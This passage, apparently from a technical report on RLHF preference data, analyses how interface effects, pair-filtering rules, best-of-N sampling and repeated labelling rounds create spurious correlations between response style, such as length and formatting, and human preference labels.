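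*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had to pool ratings collected under two presentation orders. Workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, first in a fixed order and later in a random one. The log-odds that a response was acceptable fell by 0.361 for each tenfold increase in task length in the fixed-order data, and by 0.243 in the randomised data. The researchers corrected the earlier ratings for position and for the average difference between the two periods, which changed the pooled estimate only from 0.269 to 0.263. The tasks and participants also differed between the periods, so the difference in slopes may have other causes. But if the interface effect varied with task length, correcting for average differences would not remove it.

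Developers could measure such effects by randomising the interface for a small share of comparisons, for example by removing the formatting from both responses. They would still have to decide which interface gives the labels they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. If so, there may be no underlying taste for bold text that a neutral interface could reveal, and it is sensible to collect labels using the display that users will see. Users of the finished product usually read one response at a time, so developers can treat the effect of screen position as a pure nuisance. This also casts some doubt on side-by-side comparison itself, since someone who sees only one answer may not notice a difference in tone that would decide a comparison.

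## How selecting and filtering response pairs creates correlations

Most of the examples so far have taken the set of pairs as given. A real dataset contains only the pairs that remain after decisions about what to sample, show and keep. These decisions act through the selection node of the base graph, a collider that training always holds fixed.

### A filter that links quality to length

Suppose a project starts with 1,000 response pairs in which quality and length are unrelated. A judge scores every response, and the scores rise with both quality and length. To get clear comparisons, the project favors pairs with a wide gap between the two scores. When the better response is also longer, both differences widen the gap, and the project keeps 90% of such pairs. When the better response is shorter, the two differences partly cancel, and the project keeps only 30%.

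| The better response is | Pairs before filtering | Share kept | Pairs after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| longer | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| shorter | 500 | 30% | 150 |

The longer response is better in 75% of the 600 remaining pairs. If we code quality as +1 when the first response is better and −1 otherwise, and length as +1 when the first response is longer and −1 otherwise, filtering has raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 without changing any response.

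If raters choose the better response 80% of the time and ignore length, the longer response wins 50% of the original 1,000 pairs but 65% of the 600 left after filtering. An analyst with only the filtered data might wrongly conclude that better writers write more or that raters like length.

A project that wants hard pairs might reverse the rule, keeping 30% of the pairs in which the better response is longer and 90% of the others. It also ends up with 600 pairs, but the correlation is −0.5 and the longer response wins 35% of the time, so the same raters now seem to dislike length.

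Real scores are graded, which allows a more general calculation. Let the differences in quality and length be independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and let the judge add them together. The correlation among the kept pairs is then

$$\rho = \frac{v-1}{v+1}$$

where *v* is the mean squared score gap among the kept pairs, divided by the mean squared gap among all pairs. Keeping the third of pairs with the widest gaps gives a correlation of 0.42, and keeping the widest tenth gives 0.63. Keeping the third with the narrowest gaps gives −0.89. Selecting close pairs has the stronger effect because two responses can only have nearly equal scores if any advantage in quality comes with a similar disadvantage in length.

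*Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023), a paper on the foundations of physics, traces this effect to Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic who described it in the 1940s. The name "selection collider bias" comes from McMilin's *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), which continues work begun in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022). McMilin uses Wikipedia as an example. Gender at birth doesn't depend on the year, but people need some access to resources to become the subject of an article, and women's access has changed over time. Gender and year of birth are therefore related among people with articles. When McMilin asked the language models BERT and RoBERTa to fill in the pronoun in gender-neutral sentences about someone living in a given year, the predicted gender varied with the year.

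### Filters that depend only on the texts

A filter that uses only the prompt and the two responses can't change how raters choose between those responses. Once we know the texts, learning that the pair passed tells us nothing more about the label:

$$P(\text{label} \mid x, y_1, y_2, \text{kept}) = P(\text{label} \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

McMilin cites a proof that this kind of independence is exactly what is needed to recover the original probabilities from selected data alone. In the example, raters still choose the better response in 80% of the kept pairs, whether it is longer or shorter. Holding quality fixed removes the association between length and winning.

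The filter reduces overlap. It has cut the informative pairs, in which the better response is the shorter one, from 500 to 150, and a stricter filter could leave none. The correlation between quality and length also lets length act as a proxy for poorly measured quality, as in Fokoué's simulation, and the new mix of pairs can change which Bradley-Terry model fits best.

The equation holds only if the filter doesn't depend on anything else that affects the label. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 6,858 votes between pairs of AI-built websites. Several of its filters concern only the websites, which must build successfully and differ in at least 5% of their characters. But the user must also have spent between one and ten minutes trying them out. Someone who spends five minutes on two websites is more likely to find a broken button than someone who glances at both and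 chooses by appearance. The labels therefore come from fairly patient users, who may care less about appearance than the average visitor.

A judge can also make selection depend on the label indirectly. If a developer trains a reward model on some labels and then uses its scores to filter the same pairs, the scores depend partly on those labels. Training the reward model on separate data avoids this.

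### Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree

Many projects collect several judgments of each pair and discard pairs on which the raters disagree. This rule depends on the labels, so it changes the choice probabilities themselves.

Suppose two raters judge each pair independently, and each has the same probability *p* of choosing the first response. They both choose it with probability *p*² and both reject it with probability (1 − *p*)². Among the pairs on which they agree, the first response therefore wins with probability

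$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 2\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Every log-odds doubles.

| First response wins, one rater | Share of pairs kept | First response wins, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 69.2% |
| 90% | 82% | 98.8% |

If three raters must be unanimous, the log-odds of every preference triple. Log-odds are reward differences in a Bradley-Terry model, so the filter triples those differences without changing the ranking of the responses. If length counted half as much as accuracy before filtering, it still does afterward. But preferences look much stronger than they are, which can affect later training. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and tripling all rewards without changing the penalty has the same effect as cutting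 the penalty to a third.

The proportions can also change when the raters differ. Suppose an expert and a layperson judge every pair. When two responses differ only in accuracy, the expert chooses the more accurate one 95% of the time and the layperson 50%. When they differ only in length, the expert chooses the longer one 50% of the time and the layperson 75%.

| The responses differ only in | Expert | Layperson | All votes pooled | Pairs on which both agree |
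|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 95% |
| length | 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |

Pooling the votes averages the two probabilities, whereas requiring agreement adds the two log-odds. An indifferent rater pulls the pooled figure towards 50% but adds nothing to the log-odds, so the filtered figure is simply that of the rater who has a preference. In log-odds, accuracy counts 1.9 times as much as length in the pooled votes and 2.7 times as much after filtering. The filter has favoured the attribute on which one rater has the strongest view. (If a project instead draws both raters at random from one large mixed pool for each pair, the pool's own log-odds simply double, and the proportions survive.)

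Real rules are often less strict. For instance, the two-point tolerance in HelpSteer3-Preference should also make preferences look firmer, but how much depends on how raters used the scale.

### Score margins and best-against-worst sampling

A common filter requires a minimum gap between the scores of the two responses. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how wide that gap should be. They had a Llama model score responses from 0 to 9 and built training sets from pairs with a gap of 1, of 2 or 3, and of 4 or more. They trained language models on each set by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Across the benchmarks, models trained on gaps of 2 or 3 scored 1.29 points higher than those trained on a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those trained on gaps of 4 or more.

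He and colleagues attribute this to noise in close pairs and overfitting in easy ones. The graph suggests another possible reason for the poor result with wide gaps. Such pairs tend to differ in everything the judge rewards, so the language model gets little evidence about which difference matters. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Other studies find that the gap matters, although their scales aren't comparable. In *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset, performance generally improved as the required gap rose to 2.0 and declined beyond that. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean reward with one two standard deviations below it usually worked better than pairing the best response with the worst. However, developers don't always choose moderate gaps. The pipeline in *Visual Preference Optimization with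 Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum gap and then keeps the four pairs with the widest gaps for each instruction, using no response more than twice.

A margin filter doesn't change the choice probabilities if people provide the labels and a separate model provides the scores, because the filter then depends only on the texts. But if the scores also decide which response counts as the winner, any random error in them affects both the label and the filter. A wide gap then partly reflects error that happened to favour the winner, so preferences look firmer, for much the same reason as under the agreement filter.

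Best-against-worst sampling, in which a developer draws *N* responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best and the worst to form a pair, also produces wide gaps. If the judge is additive, as before, and quality and length are independent among the candidates, the correlation between the pair's difference in quality and its difference in length is 0 for *N* = 2, 0.43 for *N* = 4 and 0.63 for *N* = 8. This filtering happens before any rater sees the pair, and people who receive the finished dataset may not know that there were other candidates.

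What a reward model learns from such pairs is the subject of a theoretical analysis by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They begin with an idealised version in which the best and worst responses come from separate batches. The two are then independent, so their earlier log-ratio formula for the reward applies. For a response that beats a share *u* of all candidates, it gives

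$$r = (N-1)\,\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

up to a constant, if no single response is very common. A response at the 75th percentile is therefore ahead of the median response by 1.1 points when *N* is 2 and by 7.7 when *N* is 8. How much better it is doesn't matter. The learned gap depends on how many of the model's other responses fall in between, so it can change whenever the language model does.

In practice, both responses come from the same batch, and the judge has always ranked the winner higher. The Bradley-Terry form then fails, because the training loss keeps falling as the reward gaps grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards are bounded, the solution approaches the idealised one as *N* increases. They also say that larger batches give clearer comparisons but leave few among middling responses, so they recommend large batches when labels are scarce and small ones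 when generating responses is the main constraint.

A pairing rule can also make the source of a response predict the label. In one experiment, He and colleagues used high-scoring responses from the model they were training as all the winners and low-scoring responses from other models as all the losers. The average score on three benchmarks was 23.4, compared with 29.4 when winners and losers came from both sources. It fell to 15.9 when the winners came from other models and the losers from the model being trained. They suspect that the model learned superficial signs of where a response came from. In the last case, training also pushed the model away from its own way of writing, which may explain why the score was so much lower.

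### An audit of five preference datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues examined five widely used open datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025): TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. Scores helped determine the pairs in four of them. UltraFeedback uses scores from GPT-4, and the choice of winner could be arbitrary when two responses tied. For HelpSteer2, the researchers formed pairs from the average human ratings. ORPO's creator kept only pairs whose winner reached a minimum reward. TuluDPO incorporates UltraFeedback and at least six other collections.

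In Code-Preference-Pairs, the correlation between comments and preference comes directly from how the pairs were constructed. The winning programs work and have explanatory comments, while the losing versions contain a deliberately inserted bug and no comment pointing it out. But in some pairs, the two programs are functionally identical and differ only in their comments. A reward model could do well on this dataset by counting comments.

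The researchers then scored every response with FsfairX, an existing reward model. In the four datasets other than Code-Preference-Pairs, FsfairX gave the losing response the higher score in 20–30% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues treat these pairs as misaligned and recommend removing them. Some probably do have the wrong winner, but the percentage is hard to interpret. If raters choose the better response 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model will score the losing response higher in a quarter of pairs. FsfairX also isn't fully independent of the datasets, since its training data included UltraFeedback.

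Removing every comparison whose human label contradicts a reward model makes every choice probability 0 or 1. Suppose two responses are equally good and raters choose between them at random. If the reward model gives the longer one a higher score, the filter discards every vote for the shorter one, and the longer response wins all the remaining comparisons. The same happens to every pair, whether 55% or 95% of raters agreed with the reward model. The reward model now determines every winner, and the human labels affect only how many comparisons of each pair remain.

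This may still improve the data if the reward model is usually right. Djuhera and colleagues tested the filter on the single-turn part of HelpSteer3-Preference by training two language models with DPO. They compared it with a filter that keeps only pairs whose reward gap is above the 60th percentile. The table shows the average score on a public leaderboard's six benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
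|---|---|---|
| All | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Only those that agree with the reward model | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| Only those with a wide reward gap | 37.7 | 46.6 |

Requiring agreement improves the scores slightly. Requiring a wide gap lowers them by a larger amount, but that filter also removes 60% of the data, so the number of pairs removed may matter as much as which ones. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, so a filter could improve the scores and still teach a model to overvalue length.

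In the audit, filtering also changed the mix of prompts. Djuhera and colleagues first combined the five datasets by keeping pairs with a good prompt, a label that agreed with FsfairX and a preferred response that scored high enough. The result had a smaller share of information-seeking and reasoning prompts than TuluDPO, and a larger share of mathematics and coding prompts. Models trained on it followed instructions less well than those trained on TuluDPO, so they added pairs back, including 3,000 for the kinds of prompts that had become too rare. Such a change can alter the average effect of a style, as it did with how-to questions and lookups.

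Any filter that requires the *winner* to meet a minimum quality score also depends on the label, because the label determines which response is the winner. Suppose a judge gives two responses scores of 9 and 6, and the threshold is 8. The pair is kept if people chose the first response and dropped if they chose the second.

### Ties, length limits and chosen opponents

Dropping ties removes a larger share of votes from pairs where people see less difference between the responses. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among the most evenly matched pairs and a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the strength of the preference.

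If 40% of raters prefer one response, 20% prefer the other and 40% call it a tie, the first response wins 67% of the decisive votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 60%. The first figure is correct for people who have a preference, and the second is closer to what a forced choice would produce if undecided raters split evenly. In the study's data, reliably detecting a weak preference takes 186 judgments with one method and 300 with the other.

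A filter can also depend on both the label and the response's position on the screen. Copilot Arena shows programmers two code completions, and *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the cases in which the programmer accepted the second, because people may accept the first without looking at the alternative. If the order is random, this filter removes those careless choices but overcorrects. In the earlier example, the better response wins 73.1% of the time when there is no order effect, and the filter doesn't change that figure. With an order effect of 2, the better response wins 61.1% of the time across all cases, but 85.0% of the time in the cases the filter keeps.

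Length limits depend only on the texts, so dropping pairs that are too long doesn't change the choice probabilities for the remaining pairs, but the reward model then has to extrapolate to longer responses. If the limit applies to the prompt and response together, it also creates a correlation between their lengths, because long prompts can only appear with short responses. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, set a maximum sequence length of 2,048 tokens for all but one of their models. Truncating long responses instead of dropping the pairs means that the reward model receives only part of the text the rater judged.

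Arena users can influence selection by choosing which models to compare. They probably have expectations about the models they pick, which opens the path style ← generating model ← annotator → label. In the French arena's data, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length is associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and other features of the text. When *What Wins a Vote?* restricts the analysis to randomly matched models, the increase in odds falls to 5.0% for length but rises slightly for bold text, from 11.0% to 12.4%. The restriction also excludes matches between large and small models, so users' choices may not account for all of the change.

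### When users decide whether to give feedback

Most people who use a chatbot never rate it, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of the ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of responses were satisfactory.

Feedback counts alone can't reveal such a gap. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 30 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Half the users may have been satisfied, with 6% of each group leaving a rating, or 80% may have been satisfied, with 3.75% of them and 15% of the dissatisfied users leaving one. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases.

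Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this problem by adding selective feedback to UltraFeedback. The plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical model reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it approximate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. Without those rates, comparable models had errors of 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan think an operator can determine these rates from the feedback channel. That seems optimistic given the example above, and asking a random sample of users for a rating would be safer.

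Copying or sharing a response is also a kind of feedback, but the absence of either action is ambiguous, because people often copy a good factual answer and rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, represent a copy as the product of two hidden events, that the user likes the response and that the user is inclined to act. They train one model to predict each event, and prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of these events are correct. The copy rate alone doesn't determine those probabilities, because a rate of 20% could mean that 40% of users liked the response and half of those acted, or that 80% liked it and a quarter of those acted.

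### What collectors can record

The most useful record is the set of pairs that a filter rejected, with their scores and the filter's exact rule. If storing or labelling all of them is too expensive, a project can keep a random sample and record the probability of keeping each pair. In the opening example, an analyst who knows these probabilities can count each of the 450 pairs 1/0.9 times and each of the 150 pairs 1/0.3 times. Both groups then represent 500 pairs, and the correlation returns to zero. The 600 weighted pairs give estimates about as precise as 450 unweighted pairs would, which is a modest loss.

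Weighting fails if the rule gives some pairs no chance of being kept. A filter that rejected every pair in which the better response was shorter would leave none of those pairs to weight. Randomly keeping 5% of the rejected pairs would preserve about 25 of the 500, each with a weight of 20. Those 25 pairs would be enough to reveal a large problem but too few to measure a small effect.

When a filter uses the label, the probability of keeping a pair has to account for the votes, so the simplest solution is to publish every individual vote, including ties and disagreements. If two raters are identical, an analyst could undo the agreement filter by halving the log-odds, but nobody can check whether they are identical without the discarded votes.

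Collectors should also record how each pair was made: the number of candidates, the models that wrote them, the judge that ranked them, and whether a user or a random draw decided which responses were paired. TuluDPO took pairs from its source collections without this information for each one. Djuhera and colleagues released annotated versions of the five datasets that mark pairs contradicting the reward model instead of deleting them, so other researchers can apply the filter, reverse it or test a different one. Those researchers still can't restore pairs that the datasets' original creators had discarded.

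## How the graph changes when preferences are collected in rounds

Records of how each pair was made matter even more when a project collects labels repeatedly, because earlier labels then influence the responses in later pairs. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, describes a project in which annotators made more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the labels came in, Meta trained better reward models, used them to train new versions of the language model, and had annotators compare responses from those versions.

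### A loop without a cycle

This procedure looks circular. Labels train a reward model, the reward model trains the policy (the language model, seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt), and the policy writes the responses for the next labels. A causal graph can't contain a cycle. But a label affects only later responses, never the two it compares, so the circle disappears once each variable has a round number:

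$$\text{policy}_{t-1} \to \text{pairs}_t \to \text{labels}_t \to \text{reward model}_t \to \text{policy}_t \to \text{pairs}_{t+1}$$

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) numbers the rounds similarly and adds each round's pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds. The labels from round one therefore also affect the reward model in round three directly.

In the base graph, raters' choices have no effect on style, but when preferences are collected in rounds, choices in one round affect style in the next. If raters in round one favour long answers, the answers in round two will be longer, which opens the path style₂ ← policy₁ ← reward model₁ ← labels₁ ← raters' taste → labels₂.

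This path does little harm within a single round if one policy writes all the responses and the same pool of raters labels them, but it can mislead an analyst who pools several projects. Suppose a company trains separate models for two countries. Raters in one country choose the longer response 70% of the time, and after a round of training their model writes 600-word answers. Raters in the other country are indifferent to length, and their model still writes 200-word answers. In the pooled data, length seems to matter only when answers are already long, although neither group's preference for length depends on how long the answers are. The analyst can close the path by holding the country fixed.

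### What shifts between rounds

Annotators can judge a given pair the same way in every round while almost everything else changes. In *Llama 2*, the average response grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Annotators also increasingly rated pairs as nearly equal, which Meta attributes to better models producing two equally good responses. But Meta had asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and it kept adding annotators, so the growth in length doesn't show that annotators wanted longer answers.

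The correlation between style and quality can shift too. A weak model may write at length mainly when it knows something about the subject. Once training rewards length, the policy may write at length whether or not it does. A reward model that used length as a sign of quality then becomes less accurate, even if raters would judge every old pair as before.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. They developed 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters. The table shows reward model accuracy on four batches of labels from late 2024, for which annotators judged responses in existing conversations.

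| Reward model's latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy on later batches was 50–51%, no better than guessing.

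The December model is about equally accurate on all four batches, which suggests that the raters' standards stayed compatible. Nie and colleagues attribute this to their nearly constant annotation guidelines. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a reward model might infer from the text which period a response comes from and apply a different standard to each period, much as the HH-RLHF models inferred the rater's objective from the prompt.

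### When the raters change too

Raters can also grow used to a style. A list with bold headings may look well organised the first time a rater sees one and formulaic the hundredth time. The same person would then choose differently between the same two responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that such a persistent shift, unlike ordinary noise, may not average out as the dataset grows.

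Labels can turn against a style even if the raters and their preferences stay the same. People who prefer 400 words to 200 may always have preferred 800 words to 1,000, but nobody asked them to compare those lengths until the policy started writing that much. To tell whether the raters or the responses changed, a project can repeat some round-one pairs in round two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for labels that change over time. With fresh labels on 400 repeated pairs in each round, the standard error of the change in the longer response's win rate is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point shift but not a three-point one. If returning raters have changed their minds about the old pairs and new recruits judge them as the first raters did, habituation is a likely explanation.

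The policy can also change the pool of raters. Suppose half of an arena's users choose the longer response 75% of the time and the other half choose it 35% of the time, for an average of 55%. The model's answers get longer, and half of the second group stop visiting. The longer response now wins 62% of the time, although nobody's taste has changed. Training on these labels would make the answers even longer.

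Developers sometimes change the labelling process on purpose. The share of responses with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's characters. Nie and colleagues then adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of data, and emoji use fell again. A project that changes its guidelines should record which ones applied to each comparison.

### How style variation disappears

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced HH-RLHF, warns that training tends to reduce the policy's entropy, making its responses less varied. If both responses in a pair come from such a policy, they will often share habits.

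Suppose a project collects 10,000 pairs in each round. In round one, the responses clearly differ in length in 60% of pairs. Training rewards long answers, and in round two only 10% of pairs clearly differ. The number of pairs informative about length falls from 6,000 to 1,000, so the standard error of the length effect grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 to ±3.0 percentage points.

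By the second round, the policy produces responses of lengths that nobody rated in the first. For example, responses might have 100 to 400 words in round one and 800 to 1,000 in round two. Even after the second round, no rater would have compared a 300-word answer with a 900-word one. This lack of overlap remains when the data are pooled, so the reward model has to extrapolate from one group of lengths to the other.

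The extrapolation can be badly wrong. Suppose raters like answers of 500 words best, and the reward for an answer of *L* words is −(*L* − 500)²/100,000. They choose a 400-word answer over a 200-word one in 69% of comparisons, so a reward model could learn that longer is better. They would also choose the 400-word answer over a 900-word one 82% of the time, but the data contain no such pairs.

### Length in HelpSteer3-Preference

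HelpSteer3-Preference shows how far a policy can move when the reward model stays fixed. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning against three reward models and collected no new labels during training. One reward model was trained on the dataset's English and programming comparisons and another on its multilingual ones. The third, a baseline, was an older model trained on other data. The table shows the average response length in characters on three benchmarks.

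| Policy | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,828 | 3,020 | 3,790 |
| English reward model | 6,920 (+278.6%) | 10,203 (+237.8%) | 13,133 (+246.5%) |
| Multilingual reward model | 1,830 (+0.1%) | 2,946 (−2.5%) | 3,607 (−4.8%) |
| Baseline reward model | 2,310 (+26.4%) | 3,558 (+17.8%) | 4,154 (+9.6%) |

The preferred responses in the English data were only 9–19% longer than the rejected ones, depending on the subset, but training increased the model's response length more than threefold. Preferred responses averaged about 1,800 characters for general and science prompts and 2,300 for code. The trained model's average on WildBench is almost nine standard deviations above the code average, although the benchmark's prompts also call for longer answers.

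In a test of the reward models themselves, the English one scored a concise correct answer above a concise incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was verbose. For the multilingual one, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Preferred responses in the multilingual data were just 3.6% longer than rejected ones, which probably helps explain the smaller drop. But the multilingual comparisons also came from different prompts and annotators than the English ones.

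The policy trained on the English reward model also used more formatting. On WildBench, the average number of bold markers rose from 5.7 to 25.3 and headings from 0.6 to 9.7. Most of the increase in bold markers came from longer responses, since the number per 1,000 characters rose only from 1.5 to 1.9. Headings became nearly five times as frequent per character, so length can't explain most of that increase.

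Formatting gaps in the training data do not reliably predict what a policy will do. In the multilingual data, preferred responses had 77% more bold markers than rejected ones, a larger gap than in any of the English subsets, but the policy trained with the multilingual reward model used no more bold text than before.

Wang and colleagues partly defend the long answers, arguing that readers can skip what they don't need and that beginners may value the extra explanation. The policy trained on the English reward model also had the highest score on MT Bench, up from 8.29 to 9.24, but GPT-4 Turbo assigned those scores. Finding out whether people want answers this long would require collecting new human labels on them.

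### Whether fresh labels correct a style preference

New human labels should correct a reward model that overestimates how much raters like length. In the example with the 500-word ideal, raters shown answers of 850 and 950 words would choose the shorter one 69% of the time. But the two answers in each pair have to differ enough in length. If raters saw answers of 890 and 910 words, they would choose the shorter one only 54% of the time.

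If raters really prefer longer answers at the lengths the policy now writes, new labels will confirm the preference, and the next policy will write even longer ones.

Most of the published evidence on repeated rounds comes from automatic labels. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that open-source projects usually can't afford online human feedback, so they approximate it with a preference model. Responses tend to get longer under these conditions. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), responses trained without a length penalty were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. *AIPO* (2024) reports that more rounds on synthetic data improved performance but worsened length exploitation.

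A fixed preference model makes the same mistakes in every round, whereas new human raters would make different ones. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of preferred features, including style and tone, moved further from that of the original data in each round. This happened both when an external reward model labelled the responses and when the policy labelled its own. In the second setup, the graph has an additional arrow from policy to label, so a policy's bias towards a style can directly produce labels that favour it. These studies show that automatic labels can entrench a style, though human labels might not.

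The evidence from human labels is more encouraging but less direct. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers compared a policy trained on about 44,000 initial comparisons with one trained on an equally large mixture of initial and later data, and clearly preferred the second. But the experiment didn't separate style from quality, so crowdworkers could have preferred the second policy partly for its style.

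The average response length of Meta's characters stayed at roughly 50 to 65 tokens across all 15 versions, so repeated human labelling does not always make responses longer. However, Nie and colleagues filtered pairs by their differences in length and emoji count and monitored both features throughout training, so we can't tell how much of the stability came from the labels.

A drift can also slow as responses lose variation, because a trait that both responses share can't be the reason one is preferred. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports five rounds of automatic relabelling in which a trait tied to quality spread quickly at first, then more slowly once both responses in most new pairs had it. However, quality then improved more slowly too.

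### Keeping old data, mixing models and varying style

Keeping the old comparisons is the simplest remedy. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for DPO. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested keeping the old data by simulating four rounds with a large reward model in place of human raters. Training on all past data worked best, though gains shrank after the third round. Policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model were hard to repair, and restarting each round from the original model was more robust.

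Much of the advantage of keeping data from every round may come from having more data. When Wolf and colleagues held the dataset size fixed, sampling from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Their simulated raters also never changed, whereas old human labels may reflect guidelines or tastes that no longer apply.

When rounds are pooled, a large early round can also outweigh a smaller recent one. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the 6,000 informative pairs in round one but only 45% of the 1,000 in round two, because the answers are now too long. In the pooled data it wins 58%. The pooled estimate is more precise than the round-two estimate, but it gives the wrong direction for the answers the policy now writes.

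Including responses from other models restores some variation. For *Llama 2*, Meta paired responses from two model variants and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. Anthropic deployed snapshots from several stages of training at once. Pairing an old model's 300-word answer with a new model's 900-word one also supplies the missing comparison between the two length groups. But the old model may know less, so its short answer could lose because it is wrong.

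A project can avoid most of this problem by asking the current policy for both a short and a long answer to the same prompt, as in the request experiment. The instruction, rather than earlier labels, then determines which response is longer. In the example, collecting 2,000 of the second round's 10,000 pairs this way would raise the number of informative pairs from 1,000 to 2,800 and shrink the 95% interval from ±3.0 points to ±1.8. As in a single round, the project would also need some padded copies to isolate a taste for length itself.

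Kim and colleagues varied other features as well as length. They used GPT-4o to infer which features led annotators to choose each response in the original data, such as conciseness or a certain tone. For new prompts, they kept the overall mix of these features the same in every round and generated the two responses under different sets of instructions. Using the same instructions for both made the responses too similar and lowered performance. This method reduced the growth in length, but it depends on GPT-4o's inferences about why people chose as they did. It would also preserve any preference in the original data that the developer didn't want.

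Developers can also change the policy less in each round, so that its responses stay closer to those that raters have already judged. One of Meta's reward models scored responses from version 12 of the policy higher than those from its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet users engaged slightly less deeply with version 12. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit.

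*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead corrects the reward model for the shift without new responses or labels. The correction can't replace the missing comparisons between 300-word and 900-word answers.

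## Measuring the effect of length and formatting on human choices

A developer whose policy writes longer answers every round needs to know how much length affects raters' choices, and through which causal path. Researchers have measured this with regressions on existing votes, experiments in which someone changes a text, and automatic rewriting. Their results range from a clear preference for longer texts to a clear dislike of them, partly because the methods estimate different effects.

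### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a style attribute is how much a response's chance of winning changes when somebody changes the attribute and everything that depends on it can change too. If extra room leads a writer to add an example, and the example wins the vote, that win is part of the total effect of length. The direct effect is the change when the content, *c*, stays fixed. For two responses by the same writer to the same prompt,

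$$\text{total} = P(\text{chosen} \mid do(\text{longer})) - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{direct}(c) = P(\text{chosen} \mid do(\text{longer}),\, do(\text{content}=c)) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the earlier invented example, requested long answers won 62% of the time and padded copies won 55%. The total effect of length was therefore 12 percentage points, and the direct effect was 5. The 70% win rate in the collected data measures neither effect, because it also reflects differences between writers.

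The direct effect can vary with the content. A heading may help in a 900-word guide and look odd above a one-line answer. The total effect depends on how someone lengthens the answer, since the instructions "write 600 words" and "be thorough" produce different texts. A developer needs the direct effect to learn whether a policy can win votes by padding, and the total effect to decide how long answers should be.

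The total and direct effects are usually closer for formatting than for length. Bolding existing words adds no content, so its whole effect is direct, including any help it gives a reader who is looking for the main point. But a request for a "well-structured" answer may also change what the answer covers.

| Method | What researchers change | What they estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on existing votes | Nothing | An association, which equals an effect only if the controls close every other path |
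| Generating a new, longer answer | Length and the content that comes with it | Roughly the total effect |
| Padding or reformatting a finished answer | Style alone, if the editor is careful | The direct effect |
| Rewriting by a language model | Style, plus whatever else the model alters | The direct effect, mixed with the effect of the other changes |

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

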